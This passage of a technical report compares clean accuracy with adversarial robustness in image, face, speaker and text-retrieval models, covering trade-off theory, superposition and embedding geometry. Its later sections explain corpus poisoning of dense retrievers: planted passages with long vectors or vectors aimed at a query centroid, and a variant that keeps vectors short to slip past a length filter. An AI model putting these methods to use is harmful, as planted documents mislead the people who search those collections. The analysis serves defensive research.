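On Pitts30k, the defence restored most of the recall under the smaller attack and lowered clean recall by about two points. But on SPED and Nordland, whose pictures differ from the training data in season and lighting, the fine-tuned models lost 17 to 24 points of clean recall. The five-point limit held on the validation set but did little to prevent losses elsewhere. Training for robustness was not the only cause, since fine-tuning SuperVLAD without attacks also lowered its recall on Nordland by 6.5 points.

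For comparison, Kira and colleagues trained both models with plain adversarial training, which has no anchor and a simpler ranking loss. It never produced a robust version within the five-point limit. After three passes, SuperVLAD's clean validation recall had fallen by 9.5 points, compared with 2.2 with the anchor. A ranking loss requires only that the right picture ranks first, so training can rearrange the embeddings in ways that harm other queries. The anchor prevents much of this.

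Plain adversarial training gave more robustness to large changes than training with the anchor. At 4/255, its most robust version of SuperVLAD averaged 32.0% across the test sets, compared with 22.8% for the anchored version, but its clean recall was about ten points lower.

Kira and colleagues ran four checks for gradient masking on SuperVLAD. Their two attack methods gave recalls within 0.4 points of each other at 4/255. Running the attacks for five times as many steps, or from three separate starts, made no difference. Recall never rose as the attack budget grew, and it reached zero at about 32/255. These results make it unlikely that the robustness is only apparent, but the team didn't try attacks that work without gradients or repeat the checks on BoQ. The study also covers only attackers who edit the digital image directly, not someone who puts up a misleading poster in the street,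 who would face different constraints.

### Faces: nearly tied on clean data, far apart under attack

Face matching is a useful test of whether clean accuracy predicts robustness because researchers have attacked many models on the same photographs. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with its attack, BoundStyle, which tries to stop a model from matching a photograph with another picture of the same person. BoundStyle makes visible edits instead of adding faint noise. An image generator recreates the photograph, and the attack adjusts the generator's internal description of the face so that, for example, the person looks slightly older or turns a little.

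The next table gives the percentage of pairs showing the same person that each model accepted at a medium attack budget. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it would accept 1% of pairs showing different people.

| Model | LFW, clean | LFW, attacked | VGG-Face, clean | VGG-Face, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinT | 99.1 | 78.7 | 100.0 | 65.4 |
| MagFace | 99.1 | 77.8 | 98.1 | 57.7 |
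| MobileFace | 99.1 | 75.0 | 97.4 | 62.2 |
| ArcFace | 99.5 | 74.1 | 98.7 | 52.6 |
| LightCNN | 99.1 | 72.7 | 98.7 | 60.3 |
| ResNet | 99.1 | 70.8 | 100.0 | 59.6 |
| RepVGG | 99.1 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 60.3 |

The LFW test has 216 pairs, and ArcFace's lead on clean data consists of one pair. Clean accuracy can't predict robustness here because the models hardly differ in it. Under attack they spread over nine points, and over 13 at the largest budget. (At that budget, people also had trouble recognising the person, so it is more of a stress test than a realistic attack.)

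On VGG-Face the clean scores vary a little more, and the rank correlation between clean and attacked accuracy is 0.74 at the smallest attack budget, 0.16 at the medium one and −0.21 at the largest. The best and worst clean scores differ by only four pairs out of 156, so this decline could easily be chance, though it resembles the pattern in binary code search, where stronger attacks turned a positive correlation negative.

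Shapira and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet and RepVGG on weak, fast versions of their attack. ResNet's accuracy on attacked LFW pairs rose from 70.8% to 84.3%, and RepVGG's from 69.4% to 84.7%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than one point on either dataset. But most losses would not show up on a test where nearly every model scores 99%, so a harder clean test might have shown a drop in accuracy.

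Earlier work had found a large drop in accuracy from adversarial training. In 2020, Yang, Yang and colleagues reported in *RobFR* that adversarially trained face models scored between 85% and 91% on LFW, while ordinary models scored at least 98%. The adversarially trained models were trained against pixel noise of up to 8/255, using a different set of photographs.

Yang and colleagues also measured the smallest pixel change that would fool each of 15 ordinary face models. Models with higher LFW accuracy tended to need larger changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and the change needed is 0.78 for avoiding recognition, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 15 independent models, and 0.44 for impersonating somebody else. The paper nevertheless concluded that the most precise methods, such as ArcFace and CosFace, "fail to substantially improve the robustness".

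Network size probably accounts for much of this. All seven models with more than 40 million parameters ranked in the top eight for resistance to avoidance, and most were also among the most accurate. Yang and colleagues were right that better training losses alone did little for robustness. Among five models with the same network, the one with the simplest loss was the hardest to fool by impersonation.

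The advantage of size didn't hold for Shapira and colleagues' visible edits. MobileFace, which had 1.2 million parameters in the 2020 study, accepted more attacked LFW pairs than the much larger ResNet at three of the four budgets.

In a smaller early comparison, *SemanticAdv* (2019) reported the opposite result. A face model trained with a cosine-based loss was more accurate than one trained with an ordinary classification loss, but easier to attack.

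A face model's apparent robustness also depends on the system around it and the type of attack. Face-matching systems first run a detector that finds and crops the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks succeeded almost every time when the attacker had used the same detector as the target, but a different detector reduced the success rate by up to 78%. The matching model may therefore look robust because the attacker guessed the wrong detector. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that fooled a model whose robustness was mathematically guaranteed, but only for changes up to a stated size. Adversarially trained models withstood the same attack.

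### Recognising speakers

Speaker verification compares the embeddings of two voice recordings. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models while testing a defence in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors and rejects genuine speakers at the same rate. On clean recordings, it was 1.25% for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.85% for CAM++, 0.70% for ResNet and 0.20% for SimAMResNet.

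The attacker adds faint noise to make a recording pass as somebody else. After 200 attack steps, the error rate was around 80% in most cases, which is worse than guessing and too high to separate the models. Weaker attacks give some evidence that accuracy goes with robustness, since SimAMResNet was also the least harmed in most settings. But it was the largest of the four models, with 50 million parameters, and the only one trained on a different dataset, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

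### What is left of the reversed ranking

The nine image models in the first table show how a reversed ranking can arise. On the Oxford landmarks, the correlation between their clean and attacked scores is −0.32, because two of the three ordinary models lead on clean data and all three come last under attack. Among the six models built for robustness, the correlation is +0.94 on Oxford, exactly 1 on the Paris landmarks and +0.77 on the human judgements. These six models are related, so they are weaker evidence than six independent models, but the more accurate ones show no sign of being more fragile.

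The two place-recognition models, BoQ and SuperVLAD, fit the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, both collapsed too completely to be ranked for robustness. After the same anchored fine-tuning, BoQ had higher recall than SuperVLAD on every test set, with and without an attack.

These attacks were too strong to rank the ordinary image models by robustness, so the more accurate ones could still be less robust, as in binary code search. But the results do count against the idea that accuracy itself makes a model fragile. After unsupervised fine-tuning, CLIP kept 94% of its clean score on the Oxford landmarks, and its score under attack rose from 0.9 to 33.4.

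## Why accuracy and robustness can come apart

Ordinary training often produces models that are accurate on clean data but whose accuracy drops sharply under adversarial attack. Some theorists think the data make this unavoidable, while others attribute it to how developers train the models.

### The argument that accuracy must cost robustness

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it find the right answer. Some of these patterns are easy to alter without changing what the item is. Ignoring them lowers accuracy, so the most accurate model uses them, and an attacker can make it fail by altering them.

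*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two can conflict in an invented classification task. Each item has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*. The other *d* features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

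Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and *η* is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If *p* is 0.95, the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so training for accuracy will favour the weak ones.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so a classifier that uses this average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

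The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − *δ* and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2*η*, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p\,\delta}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (*δ* = 0.01) can score at most 19% under attack. This maximum rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

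The 19% comes from counting cases. In 50 of every 1,000 items, the strong feature has the wrong sign. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most ten errors, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50 items, or 80%. The attacker takes one of the other 950 items and shifts its weak features to the opposite side. The result looks exactly like an item from the other class whose strong feature has the wrong sign, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and is now wrong when it does. That leaves at most 190 correct answers in 1,000, or 19%.

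More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. But the ceiling on robust accuracy depends heavily on how accurate the strong feature is. If *p* were 0.99, the ceiling at 99% clean accuracy would also be 99%, and the conflict would disappear. The argument applies only when robust features alone can't reach the accuracy developers want.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, a classifier that used only the features that correlated well with the label was robust. Adding less correlated features made it more accurate but less robust.

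### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for non-robust features in real photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the attacker's worst permitted change. Non-robust features are useful but don't survive that change.

In their main experiment, they picked a new class at random for each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the picture very slightly, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, and changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although it would still look like a dog to anyone. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

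The new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the normal data. In a harder version, all dogs received the same wrong label, all cats another, and so on, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. The classifier still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked photographs, so changing the data alone made the classifier much more robust.

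These experiments are strong evidence that image data contain predictive but fragile patterns and that ordinary training uses them. They don't show that high accuracy requires these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

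Non-robust features may not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights instead of patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should also be able to learn good representations from them alone. That test is more relevant to retrieval, because an embedding is a representation.

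In code search, the order of instructions behaves much like a non-robust feature. BinShot, the most accurate model in Uhm and colleagues' tests, relied on this order and failed when they moved blocks of code around without changing what the program does. This is weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment because it comes from only one model and the comparison wasn't designed to isolate instruction order.

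### Errors near a boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of items it gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share of items that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across.

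$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

In their example, items lie on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width *ε* with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker who can move an item by *ε* can always reach a neighbouring stripe, so the boundary error is 100%. A classifier that gives every item the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its total error under attack is 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier.

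Accuracy and robustness conflict here because items with different labels are within the attacker's reach. Where they aren't, both errors can fall together. On the human judgements of image similarity in Croce and colleagues' study, ordinary CLIP had a natural error of 12.8% and a boundary error of 87.2%. Unsupervised robust fine-tuning lowered these to 9.4% and 16.3%. A clean benchmark measures only the natural error, so it would show a difference of about three points between these models and miss one of 71. (Some robust training methods penalise boundary error directly.)

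### Are the classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tests whether real images resemble the stripes. For each training image, it finds the nearest image from a different class. Distance is the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
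| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(The last two figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.)

If an attacker moves an image less than half the distance between classes, the image stays closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that had access to every possible image of each class and picked the nearest class would therefore be accurate and robust. All four attack budgets are below this limit.

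The result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes separated classes and their task doesn't have them. The two classes in their task overlap, and the attacker is strong enough to move a typical item of one class to where typical items of the other lie. The disagreement is about whether real tasks resemble separated or overlapping data, and these measurements suggest that standard image benchmarks resemble separated data.

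That would make training the more likely source of the problem. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with standard adversarial training correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% when they were attacked. On new images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network fit the training images robustly, but most of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

Better training can improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. Adding dropout to a robust training method on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

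The separation argument may not hold beyond these benchmarks, because no developer has every possible image of a class and images outside the benchmarks may lie closer together. It also covers only attackers who stay within a pixel limit.

### Near-identical items in retrieval

In retrieval, items that differ in relevance can be almost identical. One post on a support forum might read "Resetting the board clears fault E4" and another "Resetting the board does not clear fault E4". A security patch may change only one instruction, but an analyst searching for the vulnerable version doesn't want the patched one.

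Attackers can change far more than that. GASLITE adds about 100 tokens to a passage, and the successful attacks on SAFE in one of Capozzi and colleagues' tests added about 45 instructions. So retrieval looks more like the stripes than like the image benchmarks when changes are measured in words or instructions.

This doesn't rule out accurate and robust retrieval, because the attacker is limited by more than the number of changes. In code search, the altered function must still do the same job. A vulnerable function stays vulnerable however many instructions the attacker adds, so a system that worked out what each function does could be both accurate and robust.

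But such a system would have to respond sharply to one changed instruction and ignore 45 others. The nearest-class classifier for images avoids this difficulty because its scores change gradually everywhere. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the general point that if two training items of different classes lie very close together, a classifier that gets both right must have outputs that change steeply between them.

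Planted documents are harder to deal with because the attacker doesn't have to preserve anything. The repair seller can post the false sentence about fault E4.

### A large margin is not enough

How steeply an encoder's output changes determines how large a margin a ranking needs to withstand an attack on the query. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and the encoder moves the query's embedding by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input. If an attacker changes the query by *ε*, its embedding moves from *q* to some *q′* no more than *Lε* away. For any document with embedding *d*, the score then changes by at most

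$$|q'\cdot d - q\cdot d| \le \|q'-q\|\,\|d\| \le L\varepsilon$$

In the worst case, the correct document's score falls by *Lε* and a wrong document's score rises by *Lε*. The correct document is therefore certain to stay ahead if

$$\text{margin} > 2L\varepsilon$$

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves the equivalent condition for classifiers. The next table applies it to two invented models and an attacker who can change the query by 0.02.

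| Model | Clean margin | *L* | Margin needed | Largest change with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.015 |
| Y | 0.15 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.0375 |

Model X has twice Model Y's margin on clean data, but only Y has a robustness guarantee. The guarantee depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant *L*. Leaderboards report neither the margin nor *L*, since recall and nDCG depend only on the order of the results.

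X could still survive the attack, because the condition is stricter than necessary. A single change can lower one score and raise the other by the full amount only if the two documents' embeddings point in opposite directions. If the embeddings are *a* and *b*, a margin above *Lε*‖*a* − *b*‖ is enough to guarantee the order. In the email example from the start of the report, where the margin was 0.16, the simple condition guarantees the order until the scam's embedding turns by about 4.6 degrees, but the order doesn't change until about 10 degrees.

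When documents are a distance of 1 apart, the tighter condition protects X against changes of up to 0.03 and Y against changes of up to 0.075, so Y is still safer by the same factor of 2.5.

Contrastive training doesn't directly penalize a large *L*, because the InfoNCE loss doesn't depend on how far the embeddings would move if the text changed. A network can therefore lower its loss by amplifying small differences between inputs, which raises both the margin and *L*.

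*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* estimated this kind of sensitivity for CIFAR-10 classifiers. After ordinary training, sensitivity was about 426 units of output per unit of pixel change, and accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 0% under attack. With the most robust method tested, sensitivity was 13, and accuracy was 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% under attack. Part of the gap in sensitivity may only reflect scale, because doubling all of a classifier's outputs doubles its sensitivity without changing any decision. The measurement would be easier to interpret for retrievers whose embeddings have length 1, because those embeddings can't be rescaled this way.

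For text, *ε* has to count edits, and *L* becomes the furthest that a single edit can move the embedding. Inserting "not" should move the embedding much further than swapping in a synonym, which should hardly move it. A single value of *L* has to cover both edits, so it must be large for a retriever that handles negation well, and any guarantee based on it will be weak.

### Why larger collections shrink margins

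The margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong document in the collection, so adding another wrong document can reduce the margin but never increase it.

Suppose the correct document scores 0.80 and the scores of wrong documents follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest-scoring of 1,000 wrong documents would score about 0.62 on average, leaving a margin of 0.18. The highest of 100,000 would score about 0.74, and the highest of a million about 0.79, leaving a margin of 0.01. If model Y produced these scores, it would typically lose its guarantee before the collection reached 100,000 documents, even though the model had not changed.

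Real collections are less regular. Some of the added documents will answer the question just as well, so ranking one of them first does no harm. Others will be near-duplicates with one important difference, which can reduce the margin to almost nothing even in a small collection. Anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions, can also shrink margins.

In a larger collection, relevant documents and planted documents both have more documents to outrank. A robustness score from a small collection may therefore overstate robustness to altered queries and understate robustness to planted documents.

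### More features than dimensions

Networks may also be fragile because of how they store information. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a network's internal values. A network with more features than dimensions can't keep all these directions at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Storing features this way is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

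*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, a simple decoder recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and give the same result as an empty input. Superposition works well as long as features rarely occur together, but an attacker can create combinations that ordinary data almost never contain.

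For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that minimum is 400 across 9,900 ordered pairs, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 0.2.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to compress and reconstruct 100 features. When the features occurred more rarely, the networks represented more of them in superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these toy networks superposition and robustness affected each other.

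The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained a second network to break ResNet18's internal values into separate features. This worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last stage. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed.

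*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a simple classification task. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With a fixed number of dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes increased. The attacks closely matched the direction calculated from the interference between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

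Interference could also explain why some attacks transfer between models. In the same task, 98% of attacks transferred between networks whose training data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement of features. Only 5% transferred when the data did not determine the arrangement. Similarly, in text retrieval, attacks mostly transferred between related models.

Stevinson and colleagues then made image transformers pass their information through a narrow layer. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of attack was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

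However, the models with more interference were less accurate, with clean accuracy of 58.7% at two dimensions and 89.3% at ten. Superposition predicts a trade-off only when the network's width is fixed and extra features increase both accuracy and interference. A wider network might be more accurate and have less interference. So even if the explanation is right, the support forum's engineers can't use it to determine whether the more accurate of two retrievers will be easier to attack.

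*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. In one experiment, a toy network had to represent 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four settings tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of the settings. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. However, the experiment's design made this outcome likely. Weak features never exceeded 0.2, and by a rough calculation from the published settings, the attacker could change the input by about 1, which is enough to mask any of them.

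Evidence from language models is only beginning to appear. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes itself as the first to use tools of this kind to compare matched ordinary and adversarially trained language models.

None of these experiments tested a retriever, but there are reasons to expect interference in one. A collection may hold millions of document vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions or fewer, so the vectors have to overlap. The decoder in the toy networks filters out small overlaps, but a retriever has no step after the dot product that could do this.

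### Sensitivity and the ability to tell things apart

Su and colleagues suggested in 2018 that accurate models are fragile because they are sensitive. A classifier that responds to small differences between dog breeds will be more accurate, but smaller changes may then fool it.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested this idea by changing only the last step of image classifiers. That step usually scores each class by the dot product of the image's vector with a class vector. Wang instead used the straight-line distance to a typical vector for the class. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the image vectors were at about 90 degrees to the vectors of wrong classes, where the dot product is close to zero. A small movement of the image vector can then change the dot product by a large proportion, but the distance by a much smaller one.

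Using plain distance in one adversarially trained model raised its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 by 4.6 points, but plain distance failed on ImageNet because it couldn't tell enough of the 1,000 classes apart. Wang then combined the two methods, using the dot product to help adjust the typical vectors and distance to make the final decision. The strongest CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9% on clean images and rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under attack. An ImageNet model lost half a point of clean accuracy and gained 2.3 points under attack.

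When the final decision used a dot product instead of distance, the ImageNet model's accuracy under attack was 55.3%, three points below the original, so the combined models' extra training does not seem to explain their gain. This is fairly direct evidence that sensitivity both helps a classifier tell classes apart and makes it easier to attack, although the effects are small and the models had already been trained for robustness.

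Most retrievers can't benefit from the same change. For vectors of length 1,

$$\|q-d\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q\cdot d$$

so ranking by distance and ranking by dot product give the same order. The change could matter for models such as Contriever, whose vectors vary in length, because a very long document vector would be far away from every query.

Less sensitive models aren't always more robust. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models to compute simpler or more complex functions, then fine-tuned them as classifiers. The simpler models, which responded less to fine detail, were more robust to attacks built for other models and to images unlike the training data, but less robust to direct attacks. For one family of networks, the researchers simplified the models by smoothing their activation functions, which may have given the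 direct attacks more useful gradients. If so, those models would look more fragile partly because the attacks worked better on them.

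## How the geometry of embeddings affects vulnerability

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, Contriever-MS and multi-qa-MPNet scored almost the same on clean queries, but Contriever-MS was much easier to poison. The clean score depends only on how a model orders genuine passages, whereas an attacker who plants a passage can also exploit the lengths and directions of the vectors. These may differ greatly between two models with the same clean score.

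### Long vectors

The dot product of a query and a document depends on both vectors' lengths and on the angle θ between them:

$$q\cdot d = \|q\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

A dot-product score is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the query and document vectors. The query vector's length is the same for every document, so it can't change the ranking, but a document vector's length can. Suppose the query vector has length 1. A genuine document with a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8. A planted document with a cosine of only 0.3 scores 0.9 if its vector has length 3. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would give the planted document 0.3.

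Length only multiplies the cosine, though. If the planted post has a cosine of −0.1 with another query, lengthening its vector lowers its score. One long vector can therefore rank first for many queries only if it points in roughly the same direction as all of them.

The dot product remains common because it is better at retrieving longer texts, according to *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). In that study's tests on a collection of debate arguments, passages planted to attack Contriever had much longer vectors than normal passages, while those planted to attack Dragon+, another dot-product retriever, had vectors only slightly longer than normal.

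Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models. In their one-subject test, the attack's success rate averaged 79% for the four dot-product models and 52% for the five cosine models. But two of the dot-product models are versions of Contriever, and without them the dot-product average is 59%, so the scoring rule alone explains little of the difference between models.

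ANCE is a dot-product model that avoids the problem because its last step normalises each vector, so an attacker can't make the vectors much longer. An unrelated remark scored 698 on average against a query, and an optimised passage scored only 719. With Contriever, the corresponding scores were 0.46 and 3.45.

Limiting the length of embedding vectors made the attack on Contriever-MS much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif caught the standard attack by removing every passage whose vector was longer than that of any genuine passage. A version of the attack that also tried to keep its vectors short succeeded on 9.6% of queries.

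The model may still be vulnerable if vector length is limited. In their simulation of an ideal attack, the planted vectors were no longer than the longest 1% of ordinary passages, yet they reached 62% of queries on any subject. Extreme length seems to make a successful text easier to find, but an attacker who could find text whose vector pointed in the right direction wouldn't need the extra length.

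### One direction for many queries

If embeddings pointed in random directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to zero, typically within about 0.04 for 768-dimensional vectors. Anisotropy, or crowding, gives unrelated texts clearly positive cosines, so researchers often measure it by the average cosine between random pairs.

Crowding matters to an attacker who wants one document to serve many queries. Take *n* query vectors of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is ρ, and let *m* be their average, or centroid. Its squared length is

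$$\|m\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i\cdot q_j=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Of the *n*² terms in the sum, *n* pair a query with itself and equal 1, and the others average ρ. A planted vector *p* of length 1 has an average score of *m*·*p* against the queries. This is largest when *p* points in the same direction as *m*, where it equals the length of *m*:

$$\text{best average score}=\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\rho}$$

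For a large number of queries, the best average score is about 0.84 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.32 if ρ is 0.1.

The relevant ρ is measured over the queries the attacker targets. Questions about washing-machine faults are more alike than questions from the whole forum, so ρ is higher for the repair seller than for someone targeting the whole forum. This fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that attacks became harder as the target queries became more varied.

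### The gap to the K-th result

To enter the top K, a document has to outscore the one currently in K-th place. A high average score doesn't guarantee this, because genuine documents also score higher in a crowded embedding space.

A simplified model shows how much of the attacker's advantage remains. Suppose every query and genuine document vector consists of a shared direction plus an individual part at right angles to it, and the shared direction accounts for a fraction ρ of the squared length. If *s* is the cosine between the two individual parts, then

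$$q\cdot d=\rho+(1-\rho)\,s$$

A planted vector that points exactly in the shared direction scores √ρ against every query. The table compares this score with that of a K-th document that matches the query weakly or well.

| Vector | Score if ρ = 0.1 | Score if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| K-th document, *s* = 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| K-th document, *s* = 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The planted vector enters the top K only in the crowded space, and only when the K-th document is a weak match. In general, it succeeds if

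$$s<\frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1+\sqrt{\rho}}$$

This limit is 0.24 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.46 for ρ = 0.7, and it never exceeds 0.5. Crowding helps the attacker in this model, but much less than one might infer from the scores of 0.32 and 0.84.

In this model, crowding can have no effect on a clean benchmark score, because genuine documents with a higher *s* rank higher whatever ρ is. A retriever would have the same nDCG with ρ = 0.1 as with ρ = 0.7.

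### Evidence from text retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif noticed that E5 was consistently easier to poison than MiniLM and that E5's embeddings were far more crowded. The next table covers their five original cosine models. The middle column gives the average cosine similarity between a query and an unrelated toxic remark, a rough measure of crowding. The last column gives the success of the ideal attack on any subject, which depends only on geometry.

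| Model | Cosine with an unrelated remark | Ideal attack |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 47% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 81% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 1% |
| all-MPNet | 0.00 | 1% |

The two models with almost no crowding were very hard to attack, but Arctic doesn't fit this pattern. Its queries may be crowded together but fairly far from its passages, and this measure wouldn't detect that kind of crowding.

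ANCE is also hard to explain. If its vectors all have nearly the same length, its scores imply a cosine of roughly 0.97 even between unrelated texts. Yet the ideal attack reached only 39% of its queries.

The three most crowded models in the table are also the three most accurate on clean data. Crowding could therefore explain why the more accurate cosine models tend to be easier to poison, though five models are too few to establish this.

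Li and colleagues tested whether the average cosine similarity between pairs of documents is related to the success of poisoning. They used seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors. On MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.91, but with only seven models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. The attack succeeded on 6% to 10% of queries for three of the models and under 1% for the other four, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between these two groups.

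They report no significant link between average cosine and poisoning on NQ or HotpotQA. The vulnerable models also differ by dataset. Linq, for example, resisted the attack on MS MARCO but not on HotpotQA. The 0.91 correlation is one of 36, because they compared two measures of geometry with six tests of robustness on three datasets.

Average cosine was a more consistent warning sign for altered queries. Its correlation with the drop in nDCG after a typo was 0.92 on NQ, 0.91 on MS MARCO and 0.75 on HotpotQA. For synonyms, the figures were 0.85, 0.97 and 0.71.

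The second measure of geometry, IsoScore, reflects how evenly the embeddings use the available dimensions. Its correlations with poisoning success were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. None was significant, but all were positive, so models with more evenly spread embeddings were, if anything, easier to poison.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict robustness from the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. Averaged over layers, it is a rough stand-in for the Lipschitz constant *L*. Its correlation with poisoning was 0.39 on MS MARCO and almost zero on the other two datasets. This isn't very surprising, because the average leaves out normalisation and other steps between the layers, and replacing a word isn't a small continuous change.

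### Spreading the embeddings out

Li and colleagues tried to spread out the embeddings of the smallest Qwen3 retriever by fine-tuning it with an added penalty on the cosine between documents. This is a more direct test of whether crowding causes fragility, which correlations can't show. On a set of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14, while nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355. Robustness to altered queries did not consistently improve, so they conclude that crowding is more useful as a diagnostic than as something to train against.

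The simplified model predicts both results, because reducing the shared part of every vector leaves the order of genuine documents unchanged, whether or not the query contains a typo. If the simplified model is right, the retrieval models that were vulnerable to typos had some other weakness that tends to occur alongside crowding.

The same model predicts that spreading out the embeddings would make broad poisoning harder. Running the ideal attack before and after the fine-tuning would be an easy way to test this.

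### Natural and planted hubs

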